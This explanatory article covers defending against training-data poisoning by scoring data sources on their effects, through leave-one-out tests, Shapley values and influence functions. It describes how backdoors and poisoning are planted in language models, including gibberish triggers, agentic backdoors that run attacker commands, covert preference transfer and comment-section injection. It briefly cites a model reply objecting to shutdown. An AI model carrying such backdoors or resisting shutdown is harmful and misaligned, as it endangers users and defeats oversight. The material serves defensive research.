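# Judging training data sources by their downstream effects on model behavior

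## What it means to judge a data source by its effects

Judging training data by its downstream effects is a way for a machine learning developer to decide which data suppliers to trust. The developer trains a model on data from many places, measures how the finished model behaves, estimates which data caused that behavior, and treats each supplier's next delivery accordingly. More commonly, developers read the data, or have a program read it, and throw out whatever looks bad. Much of the case for looking at effects instead comes from security, because people can plant text on the public web that changes what a model does, and some of that text looks ordinary.

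### How a model learns from its data

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine those probabilities. For each token in a training document, the training software computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the average loss. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

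The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly, so the software moves every parameter a small step the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss on the current batch of documents, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Training repeats this update over the whole data set. Each document in a batch contributes its own gradient and so affects the parameters, but these effects mix, and the finished model contains no record of which document changed which parameter.

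Developers train models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which publishes its data and code, describes a typical sequence. In pretraining, the team's largest model learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Mid-training added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. In post-training, the model trained on tasks such as search and tool use, with a checker scoring the results, and then on demonstrations.

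To find out what one supplier's data did, a developer can retrain the model without it and compare the two versions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained clean and corrupted models with the same architecture, token budget and schedule, and reported the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, P_poisoned / P_clean − 1. Such comparisons give about the most direct evidence available, but nobody is going to repeat a 15-trillion-token run for each supplier. That is why gradient-based estimates that take less compute, such as influence functions, matter so much.

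### Sources, poison and triggers

A source is whoever or whatever supplied a set of training documents, such as a website, a vendor, a user account or a device. Provenance is the record of where a document came from and how it was changed. The K2 Team lists nineteen sources for its web collection, including Wikipedia, patent filings, court opinions and Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of web pages. The team also ranks these sources, and when the same document appears in two of them, it keeps the copy from the higher-ranked one. This ranking is already a crude form of trust in sources, set by hand. It also removes some provenance, because the remaining copy doesn't show that a second source supplied the same text.

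According to the beginner's guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), developers usually share little more than a cutoff date, a token count and the main data sources. Few outsiders could therefore judge a commercial model's data sources by their effects, so that job falls mostly to the developer.

Data poisoning means placing data in a training set to change the trained model's behavior. A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior.

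### Judging by content and judging by outcome

Most developers judge data by its content. The K2 Team ran three automatic quality classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents, sorted each score into one of twenty bands, and used the highest of the three to set the document's tier. Classifiers like these score text on whether it is educational or well written, not on whether it is true.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined Poison Fountain, a service that feeds AI crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Three members of the team read a sample and found defects in 66.5% of the code documents. The team then ran the service's code through a public curation pipeline, which passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the audited code that passed, 65.2% was defective, so filtering barely reduced the share of defective code. The share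 of the service's prose that passed ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% depending on the pipeline, but the pipelines that rejected it did so because it resembled technical documentation. One rule that caused most of the rejections rejected genuine documentation at a higher rate.

Human reviewers agreed with each other almost perfectly about what was defective, but they had only 322 documents to read rather than 7.75 billion. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the humans only weakly to moderately.

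Careful reading can also miss harmful data, no matter how many people do it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) prompted one model to favor a target such as the United Kingdom while giving very short answers to everyday questions, then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers looked like training data for brevity. For example, when asked what an API is, the model had answered "A software intermediary." Other models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favor the target. The team tested eleven data-level defenses, including a model told exactly how the attack worked and another that paraphrased every answer, but none stopped the attack consistently. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of a less unusual attack, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones. Most configurations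 of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found none of the poisoned examples.

Outcome-based judgment evaluates a data source by what the model does after training on it, so a developer can detect poisoned data from its effects without recognizing the poison itself. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, audits of the trained models sometimes revealed that an attack had taken place, although they did worse when a password activated the behavior. Judging by outcome can also show that data that looks poor is useful. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which unfiltered web text produced better models than a smaller, filtered selection once the filtered text had been repeated too many times in training.

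Judging a data source by its effects requires the developer to train a model first and to choose the right behavior to measure. Filters remain useful as a first pass that takes little compute, and a developer can use both methods.

### The defense as a loop

Put together, judging sources by outcome looks like this:

1. The developer records the provenance of every document.
2. The developer trains the model on the documents.
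3. Testers measure a behavior and express it as a single number, the behavior measure. This could be the loss on a set of safe coding answers, or the score of one bad reply.
4. A data attribution method gives each document an influence score, which estimates how the behavior measure would change if the developer removed the document or gave it more weight.
5. The developer combines the influence scores of all documents from one source into a source score.
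6. The source score goes into the source's reputation, a running record of how its data has turned out.
7. When the source offers new data, the developer consults that reputation and admits the data, gives it less weight or excludes it. Then the loop starts again.

Suppose a vendor sells a developer ten thousand coding answers, and the next model writes insecure code more often than the last one. If attribution traces much of the increase to those answers, the developer lowers the vendor's reputation and either tests its next ten thousand answers more strictly or excludes them from training. Judging the vendor this way requires only that its answers together pushed the model in a bad direction, whereas a filter would have had to detect the flaw in each answer separately. The developer can also apply the finding to data from the vendor that nobody has looked at yet.

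Matlin and colleagues propose a similar loop: observe the model, attribute its behavior to data, test a change to the data, then update the rules for choosing data. They aim to improve the model rather than protect it from an attacker, and their rules concern properties of text more than the identity of suppliers. Their main caution is that evidence that data contributed to a behavior in the past does not establish what similar data will do in the next run, because the value of data depends on what the model already knows. This caution also applies to reputations, which assume that a source's past data is informative about its future data. A hostile source has every reason to make that assumption false.

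### Why the threat runs through sources

An attacker outside the company cannot edit the training set directly and has to introduce poisoned data through some source, which is why sources are worth tracking. It is less clear what should count as a source.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies public comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they do not own. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of sampled Common Crawl pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting tools.

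If the developer treats each website as a source, those 250 documents could be spread across 250 sources with one bad document each, and innocent site owners would be blamed. Poison Fountain causes a similar problem because website operators can forward crawlers to its feed, so the same service can appear under unrelated addresses. It also generates new text for every request, so Zhang and colleagues could not trace it by matching copies and relied on crawl records to show that its output had reached Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues suggest treating user comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in. Both steps require more detailed provenance than a web address.

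### How little poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presented evidence against the earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data. That assumption implied that larger models would be safer because they train on more data. The team, from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They used about 20 tokens per parameter at each size, so larger models saw proportionally more clean text, and also tried half and double that amount at the two smallest sizes. They trained 72 models, including variations in the amount of data and repeats with different random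 seeds.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with the rise exceeding 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The team saw the same pattern when fine-tuning existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

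Anthropic acknowledged that this backdoor was simple and the behavior low-stakes, and left open whether the pattern would hold for larger models or worse behaviors. Further training on clean data weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language. The team did not test whether its pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a harmful backdoor can survive post-training. The models' pretraining data was poisoned, but the data used to turn them into command-line agents was clean. When a request contained a certain kind of file path, the agent would run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 13.1% for a 600-million-parameter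 agent. However, this backdoor took more poisoned data than one that produces gibberish. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different, rarer trigger, the figure was 1.4%.

The figure of 250 does not generalize well to other attacks either. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. The count of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the number of poisoned examples needed grew with the number of strings that had to appear together to trigger the backdoor. With ten strings, most runs fell short even with 10,000 examples. For the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, the share mattered instead, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as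 4,000 among 10,000. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and found that fine-tuning removed most of the effect in their larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend with size.

The figure of 250 therefore applies to one easy behavior. The broader point is better supported, at least for backdoors with a simple trigger. A large clean corpus offers little protection by itself, and the dangerous documents can be a tiny fraction of the whole. This is a problem for the loop, which depends on measuring a change in the model. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. A developer who scored sources on those benchmarks would have found no evidence against the source of the poison.

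Whether the loop is worth building therefore depends on whether it catches harm that appears after the source has earned a good reputation, and on whether a developer can afford to run it on trillions of tokens.

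## Retraining without a source to measure its effect

The loop needs a number for how much each source helped or harmed the model, and retraining gives the most literal one. Let V(D) be the performance of a model trained on the whole data set D, for instance its accuracy on a set of test questions. The leave-one-out value of source *i* is

φ_i = V(D) − V(D without *i*)

If a model is 80% accurate when trained with a source and 85% accurate when retrained without it, the source's value is −5 points, and the developer has a reason to exclude it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how much data to remove at once and what to test the models on.

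### Testing one message at a time

An early version of this test comes from spam filtering. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from messages labeled as spam or legitimate. They considered an organization that regularly retrains the filter on all its incoming mail, so anyone can poison it by sending email. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block legitimate mail. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, one version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

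Their defense, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. The software draws 20 messages for training and 50 for validation. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the message being tested, then counts how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the validation messages. It does this for five draws and rejects the message if the average increase in mistakes is large. The small training set helps because one message among 21 has far more effect than one among 10,000.

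In a small experiment, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple threshold separated the two kinds.

RONI failed against attacks aimed at a single message. A dishonest contractor, for example, might try to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid by sending spam full of words that the bid will probably contain. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification 60% of the time. Training on this spam barely changes how the filter classifies other mail, so RONI could not distinguish it from ordinary spam by its effect on the validation messages.

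### Testing whole sources

RONI has to train at least one model per item, and it can overlook harm that many items cause together. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) therefore grouped training data by provenance and tested each group as a unit. They reasoned that an attacker who takes over a sensor or an account can poison everything it sends, but can rarely take over every sensor or account. Testing a whole group makes the combined effect of its items easier to see and requires only one retraining per group.

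Their main version uses a trusted set:

1. The developer sets aside some trusted data, either checked by hand or collected under tight control.
2. The developer divides the remaining data by a provenance feature, such as the device, the user account or the firmware version.
3. For one group, the developer trains a model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that group.
4. If the model without the group scores higher on the trusted set, the developer discards the group for good.
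5. The developer repeats the comparison for the next group, using whatever data is left.

The team simulated devices that each sent the same number of data points to a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. Only the compromised devices sent poisoned points, and they sent nothing else. One attack took points from a synthetic data set, moved them toward the other class and flipped their labels. With ten honest devices and two compromised ones, it lowered accuracy by about 20%. The defense needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defense. With 280, its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on legitimate data.

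A second attack used images of handwritten digits crafted to damage the model. Adding 90 trusted points brought a large improvement, and the gains leveled off at about 150, which is more than the 120 points the twelve devices contributed in total. The size of a test set depends on how small an effect the developer wants to detect and not directly on the amount of training data, so this comparison is somewhat less discouraging for large models than it sounds.

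The team also varied the share of compromised devices. These are the average accuracies, in percent, when each device contributed 50 points under the first attack:

| Compromised devices | No defense | Calibrated RONI | Source-level test | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.79 | 89.04 | 83.43 | 93.06 |
| 20% | 62.09 | 65.91 | 72.84 | 92.98 |
| 30% | 50.15 | 50.62 | 73.02 | 92.64 |
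| 40% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 73.84 | 92.70 |
| 50% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 83.25 | 92.47 |
| 60% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 72.79 | 92.38 |
| 70% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 56.29 | 91.36 |

With 10% of the devices compromised, the defense lowered accuracy from 85.79% to 83.43% because it rejected honest data. Its rule discards a group if the model does even slightly better without it, and removing a harmless group will sometimes raise accuracy by chance. When nine in ten devices are honest, the rule has many chances to make this mistake and little poisoned data to remove. Once the attack has reduced the model to guessing, even a crude filter helps. The benefit also varied with the amount of data per device. With 100 data points each, the defense no longer helped once half the devices were compromised.

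In a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, the same group added a calibration step to reduce these false alarms. To find the normal range for honest data, the developer swaps a batch of untrusted data for a batch of trusted data, measures how much the model changes with and without the trusted batch, and repeats this 20 times. The developer rejects a source only if removing it improves performance by more than the average of those changes plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, this threshold still rejects about one honest source in six, so a developer with many suppliers would probably want a higher threshold, which would miss some weaker poison. With calibration and 300 trusted points, the defense improved accuracy even when 70% of the devices were compromised.

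### Keeping a source out of its own test

Trusted data can be expensive or impossible to get. For such cases, Baracaldo and colleagues proposed a second version, which splits each source's data at random between a training set and an evaluation set. The evaluation set may then contain poison too, and they used a small example to show the effect.

They generated 200 legitimate points, each consisting of a number *x* and a label of 0 or 1. Positive numbers were more likely to be labeled 1, so the correct boundary was at 0. A compromised source then added 10 points at *x* = 10 and 20 points at *x* = 1, all labeled 0. They used half of the data for training and half for evaluation.

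A logistic regression model, which estimates the probability of each label, put the boundary at 2.84 when trained on all the data. Retrained without the poison, it put the boundary at −0.20, which is nearly right, but its measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. The evaluation set still contained the source's points at *x* = 1 with the false label 0, so the poisoned model's 0s counted as correct and the retrained model's 1s counted as errors. When the team also removed the source's points from the evaluation set, removing the poison from training raised accuracy from 82% to 93%, and the test identified the source as compromised.

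The evaluation set used to judge a source should contain no data from that source. A developer needs provenance to enforce this rule, because without it they couldn't link a poisoned training point to evaluation points from the same attacker.

The 2017 experiments did not cover this version. When Baracaldo and colleagues tested it in the follow-up, it improved accuracy only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. They also found that a second source can undo the protection. In their example, source A adds 40 points at *x* = 5 and source B adds 40 at *x* = 2.5, all with the label 0, which moves the boundary to 4.54. The developer correctly tests A by removing its data from both the training and evaluation sets, but accuracy falls from 89% to 78%. This makes A look honest, but accuracy fell because the boundary moved back toward its true position, so B's points in the evaluation set now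 count as errors. B can use a similar trick to make an honest source look malicious.

B's own points still look like ordinary poison, so the test can catch B. The group's remedy is to re-check the other sources each time the test rejects one, which makes the number of comparisons grow with the square of the number of sources.

### When two sources cause the same harm

Re-checking only starts after some source has failed. Suppose A and B supply equivalent poison, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80% whether the training data includes one of them or both. If the developer removes A, the poison from B keeps accuracy at 80%, so A's leave-one-out value is 80 − 80 = 0. The same is true of B. Both sources pass and re-checking never starts, although together they lower accuracy by 10 points.

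Retraining without a source can fail to reveal its effect if another source contains similar data, even when nobody coordinated the two. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) describes a support vector machine whose training data contains an exact copy of some point, so removing the original changes nothing. Language models probably have the same problem. In the work of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a gibberish backdoor, so if two websites each contained 250, removing either one could leave the backdoor in place. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed independent sources in their 2017 paper and left collusion to later work.

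The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, handles this case better. Instead of removing a source only from the full data set, it averages the source's effect over every possible group of other sources:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of sources, S runs over every group that does not include source *i*, |S| is the number of sources in the group, and V(S) is the performance of a model trained on that group. The fraction weights each group by the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The formula therefore gives the change in performance when *i* is added, averaged over every order in which the sources could be added one at a time.

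Two sources can be added in only two orders. If A comes first, adding it lowers accuracy by 10 points, and adding B then has no effect. If B comes first, the effects are swapped. The average for each source is (−10 + 0) / 2 = −5 points. Adding honest sources doesn't change this result as long as whichever of A and B comes first always causes the full 10-point drop.

The two values add up to the real loss of 10 points. Shapley values always add up to the difference between a model trained on all the sources and one trained on none, a property called efficiency. Leave-one-out values need not, and they can overstate the loss as well as understate it. Suppose A and B each contain some of the poison, but neither contains enough to cause the loss alone. Removing either one then restores the full 10 points, so the leave-one-out values add up to 20 points for a loss of 10.

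A developer could also start from clean data and add one source at a time, as Baracaldo and colleagues suggested for cases where much of the untrusted data is bad. This catches duplicated poison but misses split poison:

| | Neither source | A only | B only | Both | Leave-one-out value of each | Effect of adding each to clean data | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
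| Both sources are needed | 90 | 90 | 90 | 80 | −10 | 0 | −5 |

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to training data in *What is your data worth?* They showed that, apart from a constant multiplier, only the Shapley formula meets three conditions they wanted: data that never changes performance gets a value of zero, equal contributions get equal values, and values for separate performance measures add up. In tests on three data sets with deliberately wrong labels, inspecting the items with the lowest Shapley values first found the errors fastest. Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well for one of the three models and about as well as random inspection for the other two.

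Ghorbani and Zou also valued whole sources, using 22 British health centers whose patient records trained a model to predict cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham center had a clearly negative value, though nobody had tampered with its data. In most of the population, older people were more likely to receive the diagnosis, but the Nottingham records showed no significant age difference between patients with and without it. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that discrepancies like this explained the negative value. A negative value is evidence that a source's data hurts a particular measure when combined with particular other data, but it is weak evidence of bad intent.

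Dividing blame also has a drawback, because it can make a harmful source look nearly harmless. If a hundred sources each carry enough poison to do the whole 10 points of damage on their own, each one's Shapley value is only −0.1. Credit is divided the same way, and *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that someone who merely copies good data takes a share of the value from the people who created it.

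### Retraining language models

Exact Shapley values require a model for every combination of sources, which soon takes too much computing to be practical. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut for one kind of post-training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With nine sources, they did nine training runs, one per source, instead of 511. They recorded how much each source raised or lowered the log-probability of a fixed set of answers, and estimated the effect of a group by adding up the changes from its members.

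The addition is exact only if training reaches a perfect optimum. In practice, the estimates differed from models trained on the combined sources by at most twice the difference between repeated runs with different random seeds. The sources were ordinary preference data sets, and the team did not test whether the shortcut works for poison that has an effect only above a certain quantity.

Developers already use a simpler source-level comparison to improve quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of an open language model did this. To test a candidate data set, they usually continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with the same model after 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they assessed 25 sources in 80 short runs and chose five. They also tested five collections of synthetic text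 from one existing data set, kept the question-and-answer collection and dropped the other four, which did worse than natural text. Because sources can behave differently in combination, they then ran five rounds of longer tests on whole mixtures.

A developer can save more by testing sources on a smaller model. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed one source at a time from the training data of a simple text classifier and proposed using the resulting ranking to price data for a large language model. They acknowledge that the ranking may not carry over to the larger model, and their small experiment checked it only against the classifier's own performance. This risk is serious for poisoned data. The command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues worked far less often in their smallest model than in their 4-billion-parameter one, so a test on the small model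 would have badly understated the danger.

At every size, two training runs on identical data give different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the documents are random. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models repeatedly on many random subsets of a data set and compared the variance due to chance with the variance due to the choice of data. For a typical test example, the ratio of the first to the second, λ, was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a language model that matched questions with answers, and 0.39 for a small model that predicted Wikipedia text. With R runs per subset, even a perfect forecast of the data's effect would have a correlation of only 1/√(1 + λ/R) with the measured results, which for the image classifier is about 0.48 with one run and 0.77 with five.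 A single comparison of models trained with and without a source could easily get the direction of its effect wrong.

Repeating the runs helps, but measuring small effects takes many repeats. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the effects of removing single examples from a small network's training data became clear only after averaging over hundreds of random seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that took 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples on a small version of GPT-2, an early language model. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing. Models with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order, which removed some of the noise. Whole sources usually have larger effects than single examples, which is another argument for grouping, though grouping helps less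 when the source is one website among millions.

### What the comparison takes for granted

All of these tests need correct provenance. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed their attacker could alter data and labels but not the record of which device sent them. This is reasonable for sensors because each device can sign its readings cryptographically. On the web, an accurate record can still lead to the wrong party, as with the comment sections that Graf and colleagues studied.

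The choice of performance measure matters as much. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, showed that small, defensible changes to the measure can substantially change both leave-one-out and Shapley values. Such changes include changing how heavily false alarms count relative to misses, or what score a model gets when it is trained on too little data to learn anything. The second change especially affects Shapley values, because their calculation includes very small groups of sources. Someone who wanted to favor a supplier could try reasonable-looking measures until one gave the desired result.

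Even a developer acting in good faith can find only harm that affects what they measure. The attacks in the device experiments were meant to reduce overall accuracy, which is what the team measured. But a backdoor can leave overall accuracy unchanged. Retraining without the source that introduced it then shows no difference unless the test set happens to contain the trigger.

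## Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions avoid retraining by using one already trained model to estimate the effect of a single document. Statisticians introduced them in the 1970s to study how single observations affect a fitted model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The method assumes that a small change in the data produces a small, predictable change in the model. Much of the later research studies how badly that assumption fails and how to address the problem.

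### Deriving the influence function

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the standard derivation. Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over N documents:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ)

Now give document *m* a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z_m, θ) instead. Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing it. The best parameters now depend on ε. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this has to stay true as ε changes:

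∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z_m, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0, so dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The last step applies the chain rule to the behavior measure B, which gives the influence score:

I(m) = dB/dε = −∇B(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

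Removing the document should change the behavior measure by about −I(m)/N.

The training gradient, ∇L(z_m, θ*), describes how the document pushes on the parameters. It is close to zero if the model already predicts the document almost perfectly. The inverse Hessian turns this push into a movement, which is small in directions where the other documents make the loss rise steeply and large where the loss is nearly flat. The behavior gradient, ∇B(θ*), describes how much the movement affects the behavior. A document therefore gets a large score only if it pushes on the parameters, they can move without the loss on the other documents rising steeply, and the behavior depends on them.

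The meaning of a score's sign depends on the behavior measure B. A positive score marks a harmful document if B is the loss on a correct answer (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*), or if B is the probability of a piece of insecure code. If B is instead the loss on that insecure code, a positive score marks a helpful document.

### A two-parameter example

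Suppose a model predicts a number as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. It trains on four documents, and the best parameters are θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 3.

| Document | Input (x₁, x₂) | Correct output | Prediction | Training gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 5 | 4 | (−2, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 4 | 3 | (0, −1) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | (0, 1) |

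The Hessian is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, so its inverse is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 2. The behavior measure is the prediction for the new input (1, 1). This prediction is currently 5, and its gradient is (1, 1).

The influence score is −(1 × 0.5 × −2) = 1 for document 1 and −(1 × 2 × −1) = 2 for document 3. Document 3 has twice the influence despite its smaller gradient because the data constrain θ₂ less.

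The formula estimates that removing document 1 will change the prediction by −0.25 and that removing document 3 will change it by −0.5. The actual changes after retraining are −0.5 and −1. The estimates rank the two documents correctly but are half the true size, because each document is half of the evidence about its parameter, so removing it is a large change. If 100 similar documents determined each parameter, the estimate would be only 1% too small.

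### When there is no single best model

The derivation assumes that one set of parameters is best and that training found it. This holds for simple models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, but not for large neural networks. Many settings of their parameters fit the data equally well, so the loss can be completely flat in some directions, leaving the Hessian with no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the curvature at the stopping point can be negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

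Researchers usually replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters. For the usual losses, this rules out negative curvature. The damping term λI adds positive curvature in every direction, which keeps the parameters from moving too far along flat directions.

Damping can change how documents rank. In the two-parameter example, documents 1 and 3 score 1 and 2 without damping, and 0.8 and 1 with λ = 0.5. With λ = 2, they score 0.5 and 0.4, which reverses their ranking.

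The new formula is also harder to interpret. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that it approximates the proximal Bregman response function. Computing this function directly means starting from the trained model and adjusting it to raise the loss on one document, while penalizing changes to the parameters and to the predictions on the training data. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the damped formula gives the exact influence for this different object.

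Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with real changes in test loss for five image classifiers, removing one randomly chosen training example at a time. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The scores' correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 with retraining from scratch and from 0.52 to 0.99 with the proximal response.

The team concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed. That is reassuring for someone looking for mislabeled examples, but a developer deciding whether to include a source in the next training run needs the original quantity. Influence functions may estimate it better than the result suggests, because removing one example has a tiny effect that the chance variation measured by Vary and colleagues could hide. Removing more data makes the effect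 easier to see, but Bae and colleagues found that it also makes the linear approximation less accurate.

### EK-FAC and large language models

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. One workaround, LiSSA, estimates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without writing out the matrix. It does this through repeated small corrections, often thousands of them.

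Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of the matrix. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the activity coming into that weight multiplied by the gradient at its output. If these two quantities are statistically independent, the whole block can be computed from two much smaller matrices, one describing the inputs and one the output gradients. Inverting the small matrices is then enough to invert the block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries and the two small matrices have 10⁶ each.

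The independence assumption is only roughly true, so EK-FAC keeps the directions that the small matrices imply but measures the curvature along each one separately. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a smaller error than LiSSA for large models. However, their analysis assumes that EK-FAC gets all the directions right and only the curvatures wrong. The directions may also be wrong, because they depend on the independence assumption.

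With this method, Grosse and colleagues estimated influences in models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential texts only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. In the largest model, they included a story about the computer Hal and another about a person near death in the desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) adds that a small fraction of the data accounted for most of the influence on a typical output, though no single text accounted for much.

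The team tested EK-FAC against the proximal response rather than retraining. They also covered only some of the model's layers, searched only part of the training data and studied models before fine-tuning. They expected the method to miss abrupt changes during training, such as the formation of a new internal mechanism. The method assumes each document has a small, steady effect, so it is poorly suited to poisoning with a threshold like the one Souly and colleagues found.

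### Gradient similarity and TracIn

The simplest approach is to leave out the Hessian, which assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. The score is then the dot product of two gradients, and it is high when training on the document and improving the behavior measure would move the parameters in similar directions. In the two-parameter example, this gives document 1 a score of 2 and document 3 a score of 1, which ranks them in the wrong order.

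A few unusual documents with very large gradients can dominate gradient-based influence scores, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes. Some methods divide each gradient by its length to prevent this, but that removes real differences in how strongly documents affect the model.

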